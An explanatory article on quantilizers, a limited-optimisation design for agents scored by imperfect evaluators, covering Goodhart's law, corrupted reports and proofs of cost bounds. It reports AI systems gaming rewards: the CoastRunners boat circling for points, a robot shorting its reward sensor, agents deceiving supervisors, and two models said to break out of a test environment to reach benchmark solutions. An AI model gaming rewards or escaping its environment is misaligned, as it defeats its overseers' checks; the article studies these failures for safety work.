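# Quantilizers and limited optimisation against a human evaluator, with reliable and corrupted reports

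## An agent scored by a human evaluator

A quantilizer is a design for an artificial agent that makes only limited use of the scores it receives. It starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the things a careful person might do, and picks at random from the best-scoring part of it, whereas a maximising agent takes whichever action scores highest. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea in 2015 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the safety of advanced AI. The design is meant to address the worry that scores are sometimes wrong, and that an agent that searches hard for high scores tends to find actions whose scores are wrong.

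An agent must choose one of many possible actions, which may be as small as a chess move or as large as a year's plan for a company. An evaluator, who may be one person or several, scores each action, and the agent uses the scores to choose. People rarely have time to judge everything an agent might do, so engineers often train a model to predict the evaluator's judgements and use its predictions as the scores. The score is usually called the reward in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied this method to language in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They asked people questions, built a reward model from the answers, and trained a language model to earn that reward.

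For each action a, the evaluator gives the agent a score R(a), called the report. The action's true value, V(a), is how good it is by the standard the evaluator ought to apply. The agent sees R(a) but never V(a). A proxy score, S(a), is any measurable score that stands in for true value, such as a report, an exam mark or the points in a video game. If R(a) equalled V(a) for every action, the agent could simply take the action with the highest report.

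### The boat that went in circles

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI, describes an agent that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. Most people understand the aim of the game as finishing the race quickly, ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, but not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect success in the race, so they included the game in an internal benchmark.

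The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and drove the wrong way along the track. It scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) uses the same race to separate what the agent observes from what its designers want. In the paper's schematic version, the two agree along most routes, but in the loop the points are high and the true value is zero. Someone who had checked the points against race results in a hundred ordinary games would probably have found no problem, because people who play a racing game mostly try to race. The agent instead searched over ways of driving, and a boat in the lagoon can collect more points than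 one that completes the course in the normal way. A strategy therefore came top of the ranking because its score was wrong.

Far more capable agents still pursue the score. *Your AIs don't do what you want* describes how, in a 2026 test of their hacking ability, two OpenAI models broke out of the test environment and reached the benchmark's solutions on another company's servers.

### Goodhart's law

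This general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. He wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a regularity in past statistics tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) repeats the more familiar wording, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

A made-up case shows how the collapse comes about. Suppose an agent has 1,000 possible actions. The evaluator scores 990 of them correctly, and their true values spread evenly between 0 and 10. The other ten are worthless, but some fault gives each of them a report of 10. Someone who picks actions at random will meet a wrong report once in a hundred tries and may well conclude that the evaluator is excellent. What happens to an agent that selects by the reports depends on how narrowly it selects:

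| The agent picks at random from | Share of wrong reports | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| all 1,000 actions | 1% | about 5.0 |
| the 100 with the highest reports | 10% | about 8.6 |
| the 20 with the highest reports | 50% | about 5.0 |
| the 10 with the highest reports | 100% | 0 |

The evaluator is equally good in every row. Some selection helps a great deal, but past a certain point more selection does harm, and the strictest selection leaves only the evaluator's errors.

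Other kinds of error behave differently. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, the mildest of which is "regressional", in which the score equals true value plus random noise, so selecting for a high score also selects for lucky noise. If value and noise both follow the same bell curve around zero, an action with a report of 4 has an expected true value of 2, but the agent should still prefer it to an action with a report of 3. Ordinary noise therefore lowers the value the agent should expect from the highest-scoring action, but is not on its own a reason to stop maximising.

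The damage comes when errors can be very large compared with the real differences between actions. A distribution of errors has a heavy tail if extreme values are rare, but not rare enough to ignore. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) classifies what happens to the goal as selection on the proxy score grows without limit. With no Goodhart effect, the score stays informative and the goal rises to its maximum. In the weak form, the correlation between score and goal disappears, so further optimisation achieves nothing. In the strong form, the goal falls to its minimum. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously*, which of these occurs depends critically on how heavy the error's tail is relative to the goal's, and if it is heavy enough, further optimisation makes the expected outcome worse. The ten faulty reports above are a crude example of that case.

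Manheim and Garrabrant's "extremal" mechanism is closest to the boat race. A relationship between score and value that holds over the ordinary range may fail outside it, and extreme scores lie outside it almost by definition. In their example, an instrument reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so a relationship between measured wind and damage learned in mild weather no longer holds in a storm. This kind of failure is harder to foresee than noise because no sign of it appears in the ordinary data. *Embedded Agency* (2019) concludes that typical outputs avoid extremal Goodhart and that optimising too hard leads out of the typical range.

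The two remaining mechanisms involve interference with the score. In the "causal" kind, someone breaks the link between the score and the goal by acting on the score, as when a teacher raises pupils' marks by altering them. In the "adversarial" kind, someone with different goals exploits the fact that the score matters. Both can make an evaluator's report go wrong.

### Typical actions and hidden costs

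If typical actions are safer, an agent needs some account of what is typical. The base distribution, γ, provides one by assigning each action a probability, γ(a). One natural choice for γ(a) is the probability that a careful person in the agent's position would take that action. For CoastRunners, a base distribution built from human play would put nearly all its weight on driving round the course and very little on circling in the lagoon. The first remedy Clark and Amodei suggested was to have the agent learn from human demonstrations, because the vast majority of people would try to complete the race. However, an agent that only imitates people will race only about as well as they do.

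The expected true value of γ is the average true value an agent would get if it drew its actions from γ many times, so each action counts in proportion to its probability.

The hidden cost c(a) of an action a is the harm it does that the proxy score leaves out. The abstract of Taylor's paper, printed in MIRI's *New paper*, gives the example of an agent that is given the task of making money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash. Its proxy score S(a) is the profit, and the true value is the profit minus the damage: V(a) = S(a) − c(a).

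Suppose a crash costs $10 billion, and one in a million of the trades a careful trader might make causes one. The expected hidden cost of a trade drawn from γ is then $10,000, which a large fund could perhaps justify. But if a trade that causes a crash is also the most profitable one on the list, a maximiser takes it every time, at a hidden cost of $10 billion. The careful trader's habits keep the risk small even if nobody has defined a crash or thought of one. Trusting γ means assuming that any terrible actions in it are rare enough for the average harm to be tolerable.

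### How a report can be wrong

Clark and Amodei also suggested adding human feedback, and thought that a very small amount might have kept the boat from going in circles. That seems right for the boat, since anyone who watches it burn can tell that it is not winning. But a person who replaces a points counter makes different errors.

A corrupted report differs systematically from true value, unlike a noisy one. If a rater is a little too generous one day and a little too harsh the next, the average of many ratings will be about right. Asking again does not help with a corrupted report, because the same action gets the same wrong score. The error can also be large. Everitt and colleagues imagine a household robot which discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading, although the true value may be zero. The corrupt share, ε, is the probability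 that an action drawn from the base distribution has a corrupted report. It was 1 per cent in the example with 1,000 equally likely actions.

Corruption has several sources, and they call for different remedies.

Evaluators make honest mistakes. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes training a language model to summarise texts using 60,000 human labels. The researchers had asked the labellers to ensure accuracy. The labellers preferred sentences copied wholesale from the original, which are usually accurate, so the model learned to copy. Their preferences differed from what the researchers wanted in the same direction each time.

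A fault in the system can also corrupt an evaluator's sound judgements before they reach the agent. The forum post *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug* quotes OpenAI's description of an accident in its work on language models. A change to the code flipped the sign of the reward, so that training pushed the model towards whatever people rated worst. This alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed a penalty on the model's distance from its original way of writing, and the text stayed fluent. The human raters correctly followed their instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon wrote nothing else.

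Some raters are dishonest. A teacher whose pay depends on exam results has a reason to alter them, and Manheim and Garrabrant connect such cases with Campbell's law, the observation that social indicators become prone to corruption once people use them to make decisions. Dishonest reports are unlikely to be spread randomly across the possible actions. A rater who wants a particular product to succeed will inflate the scores of actions that favour it, and a few targeted false reports can do more harm than a larger number of careless errors.

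The agent's own actions can also change the reports. Everitt and colleagues mention agents that deceive or inappropriately influence their supervisor, and agents that hijack the channel that delivers their reward. Testing the evaluator in advance offers little protection against this, since the fault may not exist until the agent acts. A small ε offers limited reassurance too. Careful people seldom try to manipulate the person marking their work, so an evaluator may be reliable on nearly everything in γ and still be misled by an agent that looks for the most persuasive action instead of the best one.

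### Where the quantilizer came from

Taylor described quantilizers in a forum post on 28 September 2015 and presented them as a way to avoid Goodhart's law in another post in January 2016. *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization* appeared at a workshop on AI, ethics and society at the AAAI-16 conference. The forum's reference page, *Quantilization*, describes the design as more of a theoretical tool for exploring the problem than something practical to build.

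MIRI presented the quantilizer as a formal version of satisficing, an older idea in which an agent looks for an action that is good enough rather than the best. Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) explains why satisficing may not prevent over-optimisation. Suppose that an agent must reach a certain expected score and can rewrite itself. A maximiser with the same scoring rule would, in expectation, do at least as well as the satisficer at every decision. So if the agent has a complicated plan for reaching its target, and rewriting itself is easy, the easier plan is to become a maximiser. A commenter on the post added that an agent unable to modify its own code could build a maximiser instead.

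Another commenter gave an example in which Sally wants an expected prize of at least nine paperclips from a game show. A coin toss decides whether she gets eight paperclips or goes on to a final round, where the host offers her nine and, if she refuses, ten. As a satisficer she will accept the nine, so before the toss she can expect only 8.5. A maximiser would hold out for ten and could expect nine, so Sally can meet her target by turning herself into a maximiser.

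Other commenters objected that much depends on how one defines a satisficer, and Armstrong conceded that part of the dispute was about words. An agent whose score stops rising at nine paperclips gains nothing by pursuing a tenth, but in Armstrong's terms it is a maximiser with a bounded score. Agreeing on a definition would still leave a problem. A threshold excludes only actions that score too low, so it allows the agent to build a powerful maximiser, which scores well.

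Taylor's design adds a second test, based on how common the action is under the base distribution, γ. If careful people would hardly ever hand their task to an unrestrained maximiser, γ gives that action very little probability, and a quantilizer will rarely choose it however well it scores. According to MIRI's announcement, maximising may be a good way to satisfice, but it is not necessarily an effective way to quantilize. The protection comes entirely from γ, so if people ordinarily hand work to a maximiser, a quantilizer that starts from their habits will do so too.

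## How a quantilizer chooses, and what it guarantees

A quantilizer needs a base distribution γ, a proxy score S(a) for every action, and a fraction q, which is more than 0 and at most 1. To choose an action, it does the following:

1. It ranks the actions by proxy score, highest first.
2. It goes down the ranking, adding up the probabilities that γ gives to the actions, and stops when the total reaches q.
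3. It draws one action at random from the part of the ranking it has covered, in proportion to γ.

Where the outcome of an action is uncertain, the agent ranks by expected score, which is the average over the possible outcomes.

Suppose an agent has 1,000 possible plans and a careful person would be equally likely to choose any of them, so γ gives each plan a probability of 0.001. With q = 0.1, the agent picks at random from the 100 highest-scoring plans, each with a 1 per cent chance. With q = 0.01, it picks from the top ten, each with a 10 per cent chance. With q = 1, it picks from the whole list, which amounts to imitating the careful person. With q = 0.001, it always picks the top plan, as a maximiser limited to the list would.

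The fraction q is a share of probability, not of the number of actions, which matters when some actions are more common than others. If people take the highest-scoring action a fifth of the time, it fills the top tenth on its own, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 always takes it. Suppose instead that the ranking starts with a million outlandish actions, and people take one of them only once in every 10,000 choices. The same quantilizer then takes one of them once in every 1,000 choices, and the rest of its choices come from further down the ranking, among things that people actually do.

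A plan's score affects the agent's choice only through its rank. If a fault raises one plan's score from 10 to a million, the plan moves to the top, but with q = 0.1 the agent picks it only 1 per cent of the time, as often as the plan in 100th place.

Sometimes the cut-off falls within a group of actions with equal scores. Suppose that 80 of the thousand plans score above 90 and the next 40 all score exactly 90. With q = 0.1, the first 80 plans use up 0.08 of the base probability, which leaves 0.02 for the 40 tied plans, whose combined base probability is 0.04. Under the definition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), tied actions share the remainder in proportion to their base probability, so each of the 40 plans has a 0.5 per cent chance of being chosen, half that of a plan above them. Carey (2019) points out in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating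 Specification-Gaming?* that the agent can instead put tied actions in an arbitrary order. Then 20 of the 40 plans get a 1 per cent chance each and the others get none. The expected score is the same either way.

To write the rule as a formula, let H(a) be the probability that a draw from γ scores strictly higher than action a, and let T(a) be the probability that it scores exactly the same as a (which includes drawing a itself). The quantilizer chooses a with probability P(a):

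| Position of a in the ranking | Condition | P(a) |
|---|---|---|
| Above the cut-off | H(a) + T(a) ≤ q | γ(a)/q |
| Below the cut-off | H(a) ≥ q | 0 |
| In a tied group that straddles the cut-off | any other case | (γ(a)/q) × (q − H(a))/T(a) |

Dividing by q makes the probabilities add up to 1, since the agent has kept only a fraction q of the original probability. For one of the 40 tied plans, H(a) is 0.08 and T(a) is 0.04, so P(a) = (0.001/0.1) × (0.02/0.04) = 0.005, as before.

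### The probability cap

A quantilizer never chooses an action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution would:

P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q

The table shows why. P(a) equals γ(a)/q above the cut-off and zero below it. In a group that straddles the cut-off, P(a) equals γ(a)/q multiplied by the fraction of the group that fits, which is less than 1.

The same limit applies to any group of actions, because the caps on the individual actions add up. In the stock-market example, where one in a million of a careful trader's trades causes a crash, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses such a trade with probability at most one in 100,000. For any q, a quantilizer never chooses an action that has zero probability under γ, however high the action's score.

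MIRI gives the example of an AI system meant to cure cancer that finds it can lower cancer rates by making another fatal illness more common. The plan might score very well because fewer people would die of cancer. But if γ represents what people do when they try to cure cancer, the plan has almost no probability under γ, and it may still be very unlikely even if a quantilizer makes it ten or a hundred times more probable.

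In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) proved a limit of the same form for a method that combines several AI models and can decline to answer. For every possible set of unsafe outputs, the method's risk of producing an output in that set is at most a chosen multiple of the average risk among the safest models.

### From the cap to a bound on hidden cost

Let c(a) be the hidden cost of action a, and assume for now that it is never negative. The expected hidden cost of the quantilizer is the sum of P(a)c(a) over all actions. Since P(a) is at most γ(a)/q, and multiplying both sides of an inequality by a non-negative number preserves it, each term is at most γ(a)c(a)/q. Adding up the terms gives

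expected cost under P ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under γ.

With q = 0.1, the quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most ten times that of the base distribution, and with q = 0.01 at most a hundred times. The proof assumes only that c is non-negative, so the bound holds for every such cost function, including those the designers have never considered. The agent does not need to know or estimate c.

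Now suppose that two of the thousand plans each carry a hidden cost of 500 and the others carry none. A careful person who picks a plan at random has a 2 in 1,000 chance of incurring 500, so γ's expected cost is 1. What the agent can expect to incur depends on where the two costly plans fall in the ranking. The worst case is that they have the two highest scores, or for a maximiser that one of them has the highest:

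| Agent | Plans it picks from | Bound on expected cost | Expected cost in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator (q = 1) | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.002 | 2 | 500 | 500 |
| Maximiser within the list (q = 0.001) | 1 | 1,000 | 500 |

The bound in the last row is loose because no plan has a cost above 500. If one plan had a cost of 1,000 and the rest had none, γ's expected cost would still be 1, but the maximiser could incur the full 1,000.

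These are worst cases, and the expected cost may well be lower. If hidden costs were unrelated to scores, the costly plans would be no more likely to fall in the top 100 than in any other 100, and the expected cost would be 1 for any q. If both costly plans scored badly, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would never pick them. But neither case is safe to assume, since a plan can score well because it does harm, as when a trade makes money by crashing the market.

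The bound applies to the average cost. In the thousand-plan example, an expected cost of 10 means a 2 per cent chance of losing 500 and a 98 per cent chance of losing nothing. The average may be all the designers care about if they could recover from a loss of 500 and learn from it, but if nobody could undo the loss, they will want to consider the 2 per cent chance itself.

### Why no other rule does better

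Many rules would keep hidden costs down. Most people would consider an agent that always did nothing cautious, and they would say the same of an imitator, which is more useful. The advantage of a quantilizer with fraction q is that it has the highest expected proxy score of any rule whose expected cost is at most 1/q times that of γ for every non-negative cost function.

Taylor's proof first shows that any rule satisfying the cost bound must also obey the probability cap. Suppose a rule breaks the cap for one action, a*, so that P(a*) > γ(a*)/q. Consider a cost function that assigns 1/γ(a*) to a* and zero to every other action. Its expected value under γ is γ(a*) × 1/γ(a*) = 1. Its expected value under the rule is P(a*)/γ(a*), which is more than 1/q. The rule therefore breaks the cost bound, which must hold for every cost function. If γ(a*) is zero, any positive cost on a* works, because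 the expected cost is zero under the base distribution and positive under the rule.

In the thousand-plan example with q = 0.1, the cap on each plan's probability is 1 per cent. Suppose an agent picks one plan 2 per cent of the time. If that plan has a hidden cost of 1,000 and the rest have none, γ's expected cost is 1 and the agent's is 20, twice the bound of 10.

The agent must now find the highest expected score under the cap. It has a total probability of 1 to distribute, and can put at most γ(a)/q on each action a. If some action a is below its cap while a lower-scoring action b has some probability, the agent can move a small amount of probability, δ, from b to a. This raises the expected score by δ × (S(a) − S(b)) without breaking the cap. The agent can keep making such improvements until every action above some cut-off score is at its cap and every action below it has zero probability,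 at which point the agent is a quantilizer. With a thousand equally likely plans and a cap of 1 per cent on each, it must spread its choices over at least 100 plans, and it does best by using the 100 with the highest scores.

The result concerns the proxy score, which is the only thing the agent can observe. The quantilizer may not have the highest true value among the rules that satisfy the bound, since another rule might happen to avoid the harmful plans.

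The quantilizer chooses at random to stay within the cap on each plan's probability. An agent that always took the plan in 100th place would avoid the very top of the ranking, where the danger may be, but it would give a probability of 1 to a plan that γ chooses once in 1,000 times. That breaks the cap by as much as always taking the top plan. If the plan in 100th place is one of the two costly ones, the agent incurs a cost of 500 every time. A fixed choice is safe only if that particular plan is safe, and the agent's only information about that is the low average cost of γ.

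The problem is worse when the actions form a continuum, such as the possible angles of a steering wheel. Each exact angle may then have zero probability under γ, so any rule that settles on a single one can do unlimited harm. Carey notes that this includes rules that choose the action with the highest weighted sum of score and similarity to human demonstrations.

Another suggestion is to discard the very top of the ranking and draw from the plans just below it, for instance those in places 11 to 110. This obeys the same cap as drawing from the top 100, and the worst-case hidden cost is still 10 because both costly plans could be in that range. On the theorem's assumptions, then, discarding the top lowers the average score without improving the guarantee. The suggestion makes sense for a designer who knows more than the theorem assumes. In the earlier example with ten worthless actions at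 the top of the ranking, someone who knew where the errors were could have avoided them all by skipping ten places.

The same goes for other kinds of knowledge about costs. The theorem requires protection against every non-negative cost function, however far-fetched. If the designers were certain that only plans involving borrowing money could do hidden harm, the agent would need to apply the cap only to those plans, and could take the best of the others every time. MIRI mentions a variant by Taylor called "targeted-impact" quantilization, in which the designers specify a restricted domain where the agent must have a low impact, without requiring a low impact overall. This could capture more of the benefit of maximising without a proportional increase in cost. But the designers lose the guarantee against any cost function they rule out, so they need to be right to rule it out.

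### Maximising the worst case

Taylor also arrived at the quantilizer from a different direction, with an assumption about how accurate the score is. Suppose the agent, which cannot see the true value V(a), does know that the score is accurate to within k on average, if one draws actions from γ:

expected value of |S(a) − V(a)| under γ ≤ k

Rare errors make it difficult to estimate k by drawing some plans from γ and checking each one thoroughly. Someone who checked a random 100 of the thousand plans would miss both misscored plans about four times in five, and would then conclude that the score was perfect.

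Even when k is known exactly, it barely limits the error for any single plan. With a thousand equally likely plans and k = 1, the score could be right for 999 and wrong by 1,000 for the other. Goodhart's law suggests that a maximiser might pick that plan.

Taylor therefore asked how an agent should choose to get the best possible guarantee. This can be pictured as a game in which the agent first announces its probability of choosing each action. An adversary, who knows these probabilities but not which action will come up, then sets the true values to make the agent's expected true value as low as possible within the limit k. The agent may also do nothing, which has a value of zero.

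The adversary would never set a true value above the score, since that would use up some of the permitted error to help the agent. So S(a) − V(a) is never negative, and it serves as the hidden cost c(a). To raise the expected cost under γ by 1 through action a alone, the adversary must add 1/γ(a) to c(a), which raises the agent's expected cost by P(a)/γ(a). The adversary therefore does the most damage by putting all the cost on the action with the greatest P(a)/γ(a). If that ratio is 1/q, the agent's expected loss is k/q.

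The agent's problem is now the one that the optimality proof has already solved. For any given limit 1/q on the ratio, it gets the highest expected score by being a quantilizer. Its guaranteed true value is then

(average score in the top fraction q) − k/q.

Carey obtains the same guarantee and suggests why k might be small when γ comes from human demonstrations. A teacher may leave things out of the explicit instructions, but a good teacher will demonstrate any required behaviour that the instructions omit, so mistakes that the score overlooks should be rare in the demonstrations. Carey also confirms that staying within γ is important, because an agent that gives any probability to an action that never appears in the demonstrations may do arbitrarily badly.

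To see the trade-off in numbers, suppose that the scores of the thousand plans run evenly from 0 to 100 and that k = 1:

| q | Average score | Largest expected loss, k/q | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1 | 49 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 2 | 73 |
| 0.14 | 93 | about 7 | about 86 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 10 | 85 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 100 | −0.5 |
| 0.001 | about 100 | 1,000 | about −900 |

The maximiser in the last row could lose 1,000 here, compared with 500 before, because the adversary can put all the hidden harm on one plan. Lowering q from 0.1 to 0.01 adds only 4.5 points to the average score but raises the possible loss by 90. By this standard, the agent would do slightly better to stay idle at q = 0.01.

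The guarantee is highest at a q of about 0.14, but the best q depends on k. If the score were accurate only to within 10 on average (k = 10), the best q would be about 0.45, with a guaranteed value of about 55. The less accurate the score, the closer the agent should stay to imitation. If k were more than 50, even the imitator's guarantee would be negative and the agent would do nothing. Acting half the time would not help, because it would halve the guarantee, whether positive or negative.

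How much the scores differ also matters. If they ranged only from 50 to 51, with k = 1, the agent could gain at most about half a point by selecting, while lowering q from 1 to 0.5 would double its possible loss, so imitation would give the best guarantee.

Preparing for the worst case is partly justified, even though the adversary is imaginary, because the agent's own search favours actions whose scores are too high and so can have the same effect as an adversary. The errors may still do less damage than the limit k permits. A designer who knew the statistical distributions of the errors and of the true values could calculate which place in the ranking had the highest expected true value, and have the agent take that action every time, without randomising. But the calculation can be very sensitive to small mistakes about how often extreme errors occur, and those are usually the errors about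 which there is least evidence. The quantilizer needs only a limit on the average error under γ, but its choice is more pessimistic.

The designer must average the absolute errors, or at least the overestimates. If plans that are better than their scores could cancel out plans that are worse, the average error could be zero even when half the plans on the list are dangerous. The quantilizer might then pick only from that half.

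### When the base distribution is costly

Every guarantee so far is relative to γ. If γ's expected hidden cost is 1, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has an expected hidden cost of at most 10, which may be an acceptable trade-off. But if γ's expected hidden cost is 50, the theorem only guarantees that the quantilizer's is at most 500.

A quantilizer may give no protection if too many of the thousand plans are harmful. Suppose that 100 of them, not two, carry a hidden cost of 500. The careful person who picks at random now has an expected cost of 50. In the worst case, these 100 plans also have the highest scores, so a quantilizer with q = 0.1 always picks one of them. Its expected cost is then 500, the same as the maximiser's. This can happen whenever the harmful share of γ is at least as large as q. A larger q would reduce the worst-case expected cost, but not below 50, which is the imitator's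 expected cost.

Very rare harms can also be a problem if they are severe enough. If a careful person would cause a disaster once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may cause it as often as once in 10,000. Whether that is tolerable depends on the disaster and on how many decisions the agent makes. The bound applies to a single choice from γ, so repeated choices need a separate analysis.

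The theorem also assumes that the agent draws from exactly the right distribution. As Carey points out, an agent that learns from demonstrations has only a sample of what people do, and its training only approximates the quantilizer's rule. If its model of γ makes a dangerous plan five times as likely as it is for a careful person, the agent may choose that plan up to 5/q times as often as the person would.

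Taylor worried that small human decisions may have large, unforeseeable consequences, so that perhaps most ordinary actions eventually turn out either very good or very bad. Someone who acts normally would then cause great hidden harm on average, offset by hidden benefits. A quantilizer that starts from this person's habits could keep most of the harm, or multiply it by up to 1/q, without keeping the benefits.

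## The trusted distribution, the sign of hidden effects and the choice of q

A score can leave out good effects as well as bad ones. A trade that makes a modest profit may also steady a falling market or keep a useful company in business. The quantilizer's guarantee limits how much hidden harm the agent does compared with the base distribution, γ, but it does not ensure that the agent produces the hidden benefits that γ would have. Whether quantilizing is still the best strategy depends on how large the hidden harms and benefits can be.

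### The robust reward problem

Carey splits the true value of an action into two parts:

V(a) = S(a) + I(a)

The agent knows the proxy score S(a), which Carey calls the explicit reward and writes as U(a). The implicit reward, I(a), is everything the score leaves out, and the agent does not know it. I(a) is negative for a hidden cost and positive for a hidden benefit, so a hidden cost of 500 is an implicit reward of −500.

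The agent also knows that the actions people demonstrate, which it treats as draws from γ, lose at most k on average:

expected I(a) under γ ≥ −k

This condition lets harms and benefits cancel. If a demonstrator's actions do 1,000 units of hidden harm half the time and 1,000 units of hidden good the other half, the demonstrator satisfies the condition with k = 0.

A strategy's guarantee is the lowest expected true value it could have, given what the agent knows. Carey calls this set-up a robust reward problem and shows that the strategy with the best guarantee depends on the limits the agent can place on I(a):

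| Known limit on I(a) | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|
| At most b | Quantilizing | (average score in the top fraction q) − k/q − (1/q − 1)b |
| At least −L | Maximising or imitating, whichever guarantees more | (highest score) − L, or (average score under γ) − k |
| None | Imitating | (average score under γ) − k |

The guarantee for quantilizing follows from the cost bound. That bound needs a cost that is never negative, whereas I(a) can have either sign. But b − I(a), the amount by which an action falls short of the best possible hidden effect, is never negative. Its expected value under γ is at most b + k, so under the quantilizer it is at most (b + k)/q. Therefore

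expected I(a) under the quantilizer ≥ b − (b + k)/q = −k/q − (1/q − 1)b

Adding the average score gives the formula in the table. If b = 0, there are no hidden benefits and the loss is at most k/q, as before. Carey also shows that no other strategy has a better guarantee when there is only an upper limit.

Oddly, the guarantee gets worse as the possible benefits grow. Take the thousand equally likely plans again, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100 and k = 1:

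| Largest possible hidden benefit, b | Best q | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 86 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 72 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 63 |
| 25 | 0.72 | 53 |
| 49 or more | 1 | 49 |

The reason is that many small hidden benefits can offset one very large hidden harm in the average. With b = 10, suppose that 999 plans each have a hidden benefit of 10 and the last has a hidden harm of 10,990. The average hidden effect is still −1, so the demonstrations look nearly harmless. If the harmful plan is among the 100 with the highest scores, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks it 1 per cent of the time, and the quantilizer's expected hidden effect is −100. If hidden benefits can be as large as 49, the agent can do no better than imitate.

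### A floor under the harm

Now suppose that hidden benefits can be any size but no action can cause more than L of hidden harm. A maximiser then gets at least the highest score minus L, and an imitator still loses at most k on average.

A quantilizer does worse than the maximiser here. Suppose L = 20, k = 1 and q = 0.1. The top 100 plans could all have a hidden effect of −20, as long as the other 900 have hidden effects of about +1.1 each, so that the average is −1. The quantilizer picks only from the top 100, so it guarantees 95 − 20 = 75. The maximiser also loses 20, but it starts from a score of 100 and guarantees 80. The imitator guarantees only 49. If L were 60, the maximiser's guarantee would fall to 40 and the quantilizer's to 35, and imitation would be best because it would still guarantee 49.

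Carey's proof for this case supports the claim that no strategy can guarantee more than the higher of the maximiser's and the imitator's guarantees, which is enough to rule out quantilizing as the best choice. The theorem as worded is too strong. It puts every strategy's guarantee at or below both of these, which is false when the two guarantees differ, because the higher one exceeds the lower.

A floor can favour maximising even without hidden benefits. With k = 1 and b = 0, the best quantilizer guarantees about 86. If the designers also knew that no plan could cause hidden harm greater than 10, a maximiser would guarantee 90. Quantilizing is therefore most useful where a single action could do great damage.

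### No limit in either direction

If there is no bound on I(a), every strategy except exact imitation of γ can do arbitrarily badly. Any other strategy must choose some action more often than γ does and another less often. Suppose the first action does hidden harm and the second does hidden good, in amounts that cancel in expectation under γ. Under the other strategy, the expected harm exceeds the expected good, and scaling up both effects increases the loss without limit.

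For example, suppose the highest-scoring of the thousand plans does a million units of hidden harm and the lowest-scoring does a million units of hidden good. An imitator picks them equally often, so its expected hidden effect is zero. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks the harmful plan 1 per cent of the time and never picks the beneficial one, so its expected loss is 10,000 units. Even with q = 0.99, which discards only the ten lowest-scoring plans, the expected loss is about 1,010 units.

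### Butterfly effects

Taylor worries about "butterfly effects", the distant consequences of small decisions, which are a realistic version of this case. For example, someone who leaves home a minute late may meet a different person, take a different job and change many other lives.

Suppose half of the thousand plans eventually do a million units of good and the other half do a million units of harm. A person's choice among them has an expected hidden effect of zero. But Taylor's cost bound counts only the harm, which is 500,000 on average. For a quantilizer with q = 0.1, the bound is therefore 5 million, which is more harm than any plan could do, so the theorem is still true but gives no protection.

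A quantilizer would do no worse than a person on average if these distant effects were unrelated to the scores, but a very capable agent might foresee some of them. Suppose the score is a fund's profit over ten years, and the agent can work out which of many unremarkable trades will lead, through a long chain of events, to a food shortage from which the fund profits. A human trader makes these trades as often as any others, without knowing where they lead, but the agent ranks them at the top. Since they are common under γ, the probability cap hardly restricts them, and the agent can choose the harmful trades every time while dropping those that would have done good.

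Taylor left open how serious this problem is in practice. Carey thought it appropriate to treat a fully general, autonomous task as a case with no limits, because the demonstrated actions could affect the whole future. Imitation would then be the only strategy with a guarantee. Carey saw some consolation in this, since researchers could work on imitating human reasoning, for instance by emulating brains or dividing hard questions into parts small enough for people to answer. However, such systems might think faster than people but no better.

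Carey thought Taylor's assumption might suit some narrower tasks if doing modestly better than the human demonstrator is enough, the score and the demonstrations together cover everything important, and the agent does not make great unseen benefits rarer. The last condition is the hardest to check because nobody can measure unseen benefits.

### What the base distribution makes common

A quantilizer also needs a base distribution in which useful plans are reasonably common and dangerous ones are rare. Alexander Turner and Garrett Baker, two critics of designs that search for highly rated plans, asked what this distribution would be and whether a suitable q would exist if every possible plan were equally likely. Jeremy Gillen, an AI safety researcher, answered that the base distribution should imitate people, or at least consist of plans whose outcomes people can evaluate. Treating all plans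 as equally likely would make useful ones extremely rare. If only one plan in a billion were useful, q would have to be about one in a billion for the quantilizer to be useful, and the cap would then allow up to a billion times as much hidden harm as the base distribution.

Equal probabilities can also favour plans that gain power. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli proved this for quantilizers in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They illustrate the general idea with Pac-Man, where the player can go left and die at once, or go right and get either a cherry or an apple. Going right counts as seeking power because it keeps more outcomes available.

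Suppose a quantilizer with q = 0.5 chooses among these three outcomes, and γ gives each a probability of one third. It picks the outcome with the highest score two thirds of the time and the second highest one third of the time. There are six ways to assign three different scores to the outcomes. In two of them, death has the highest score, so the agent will probably die. In the other four, it will probably survive.

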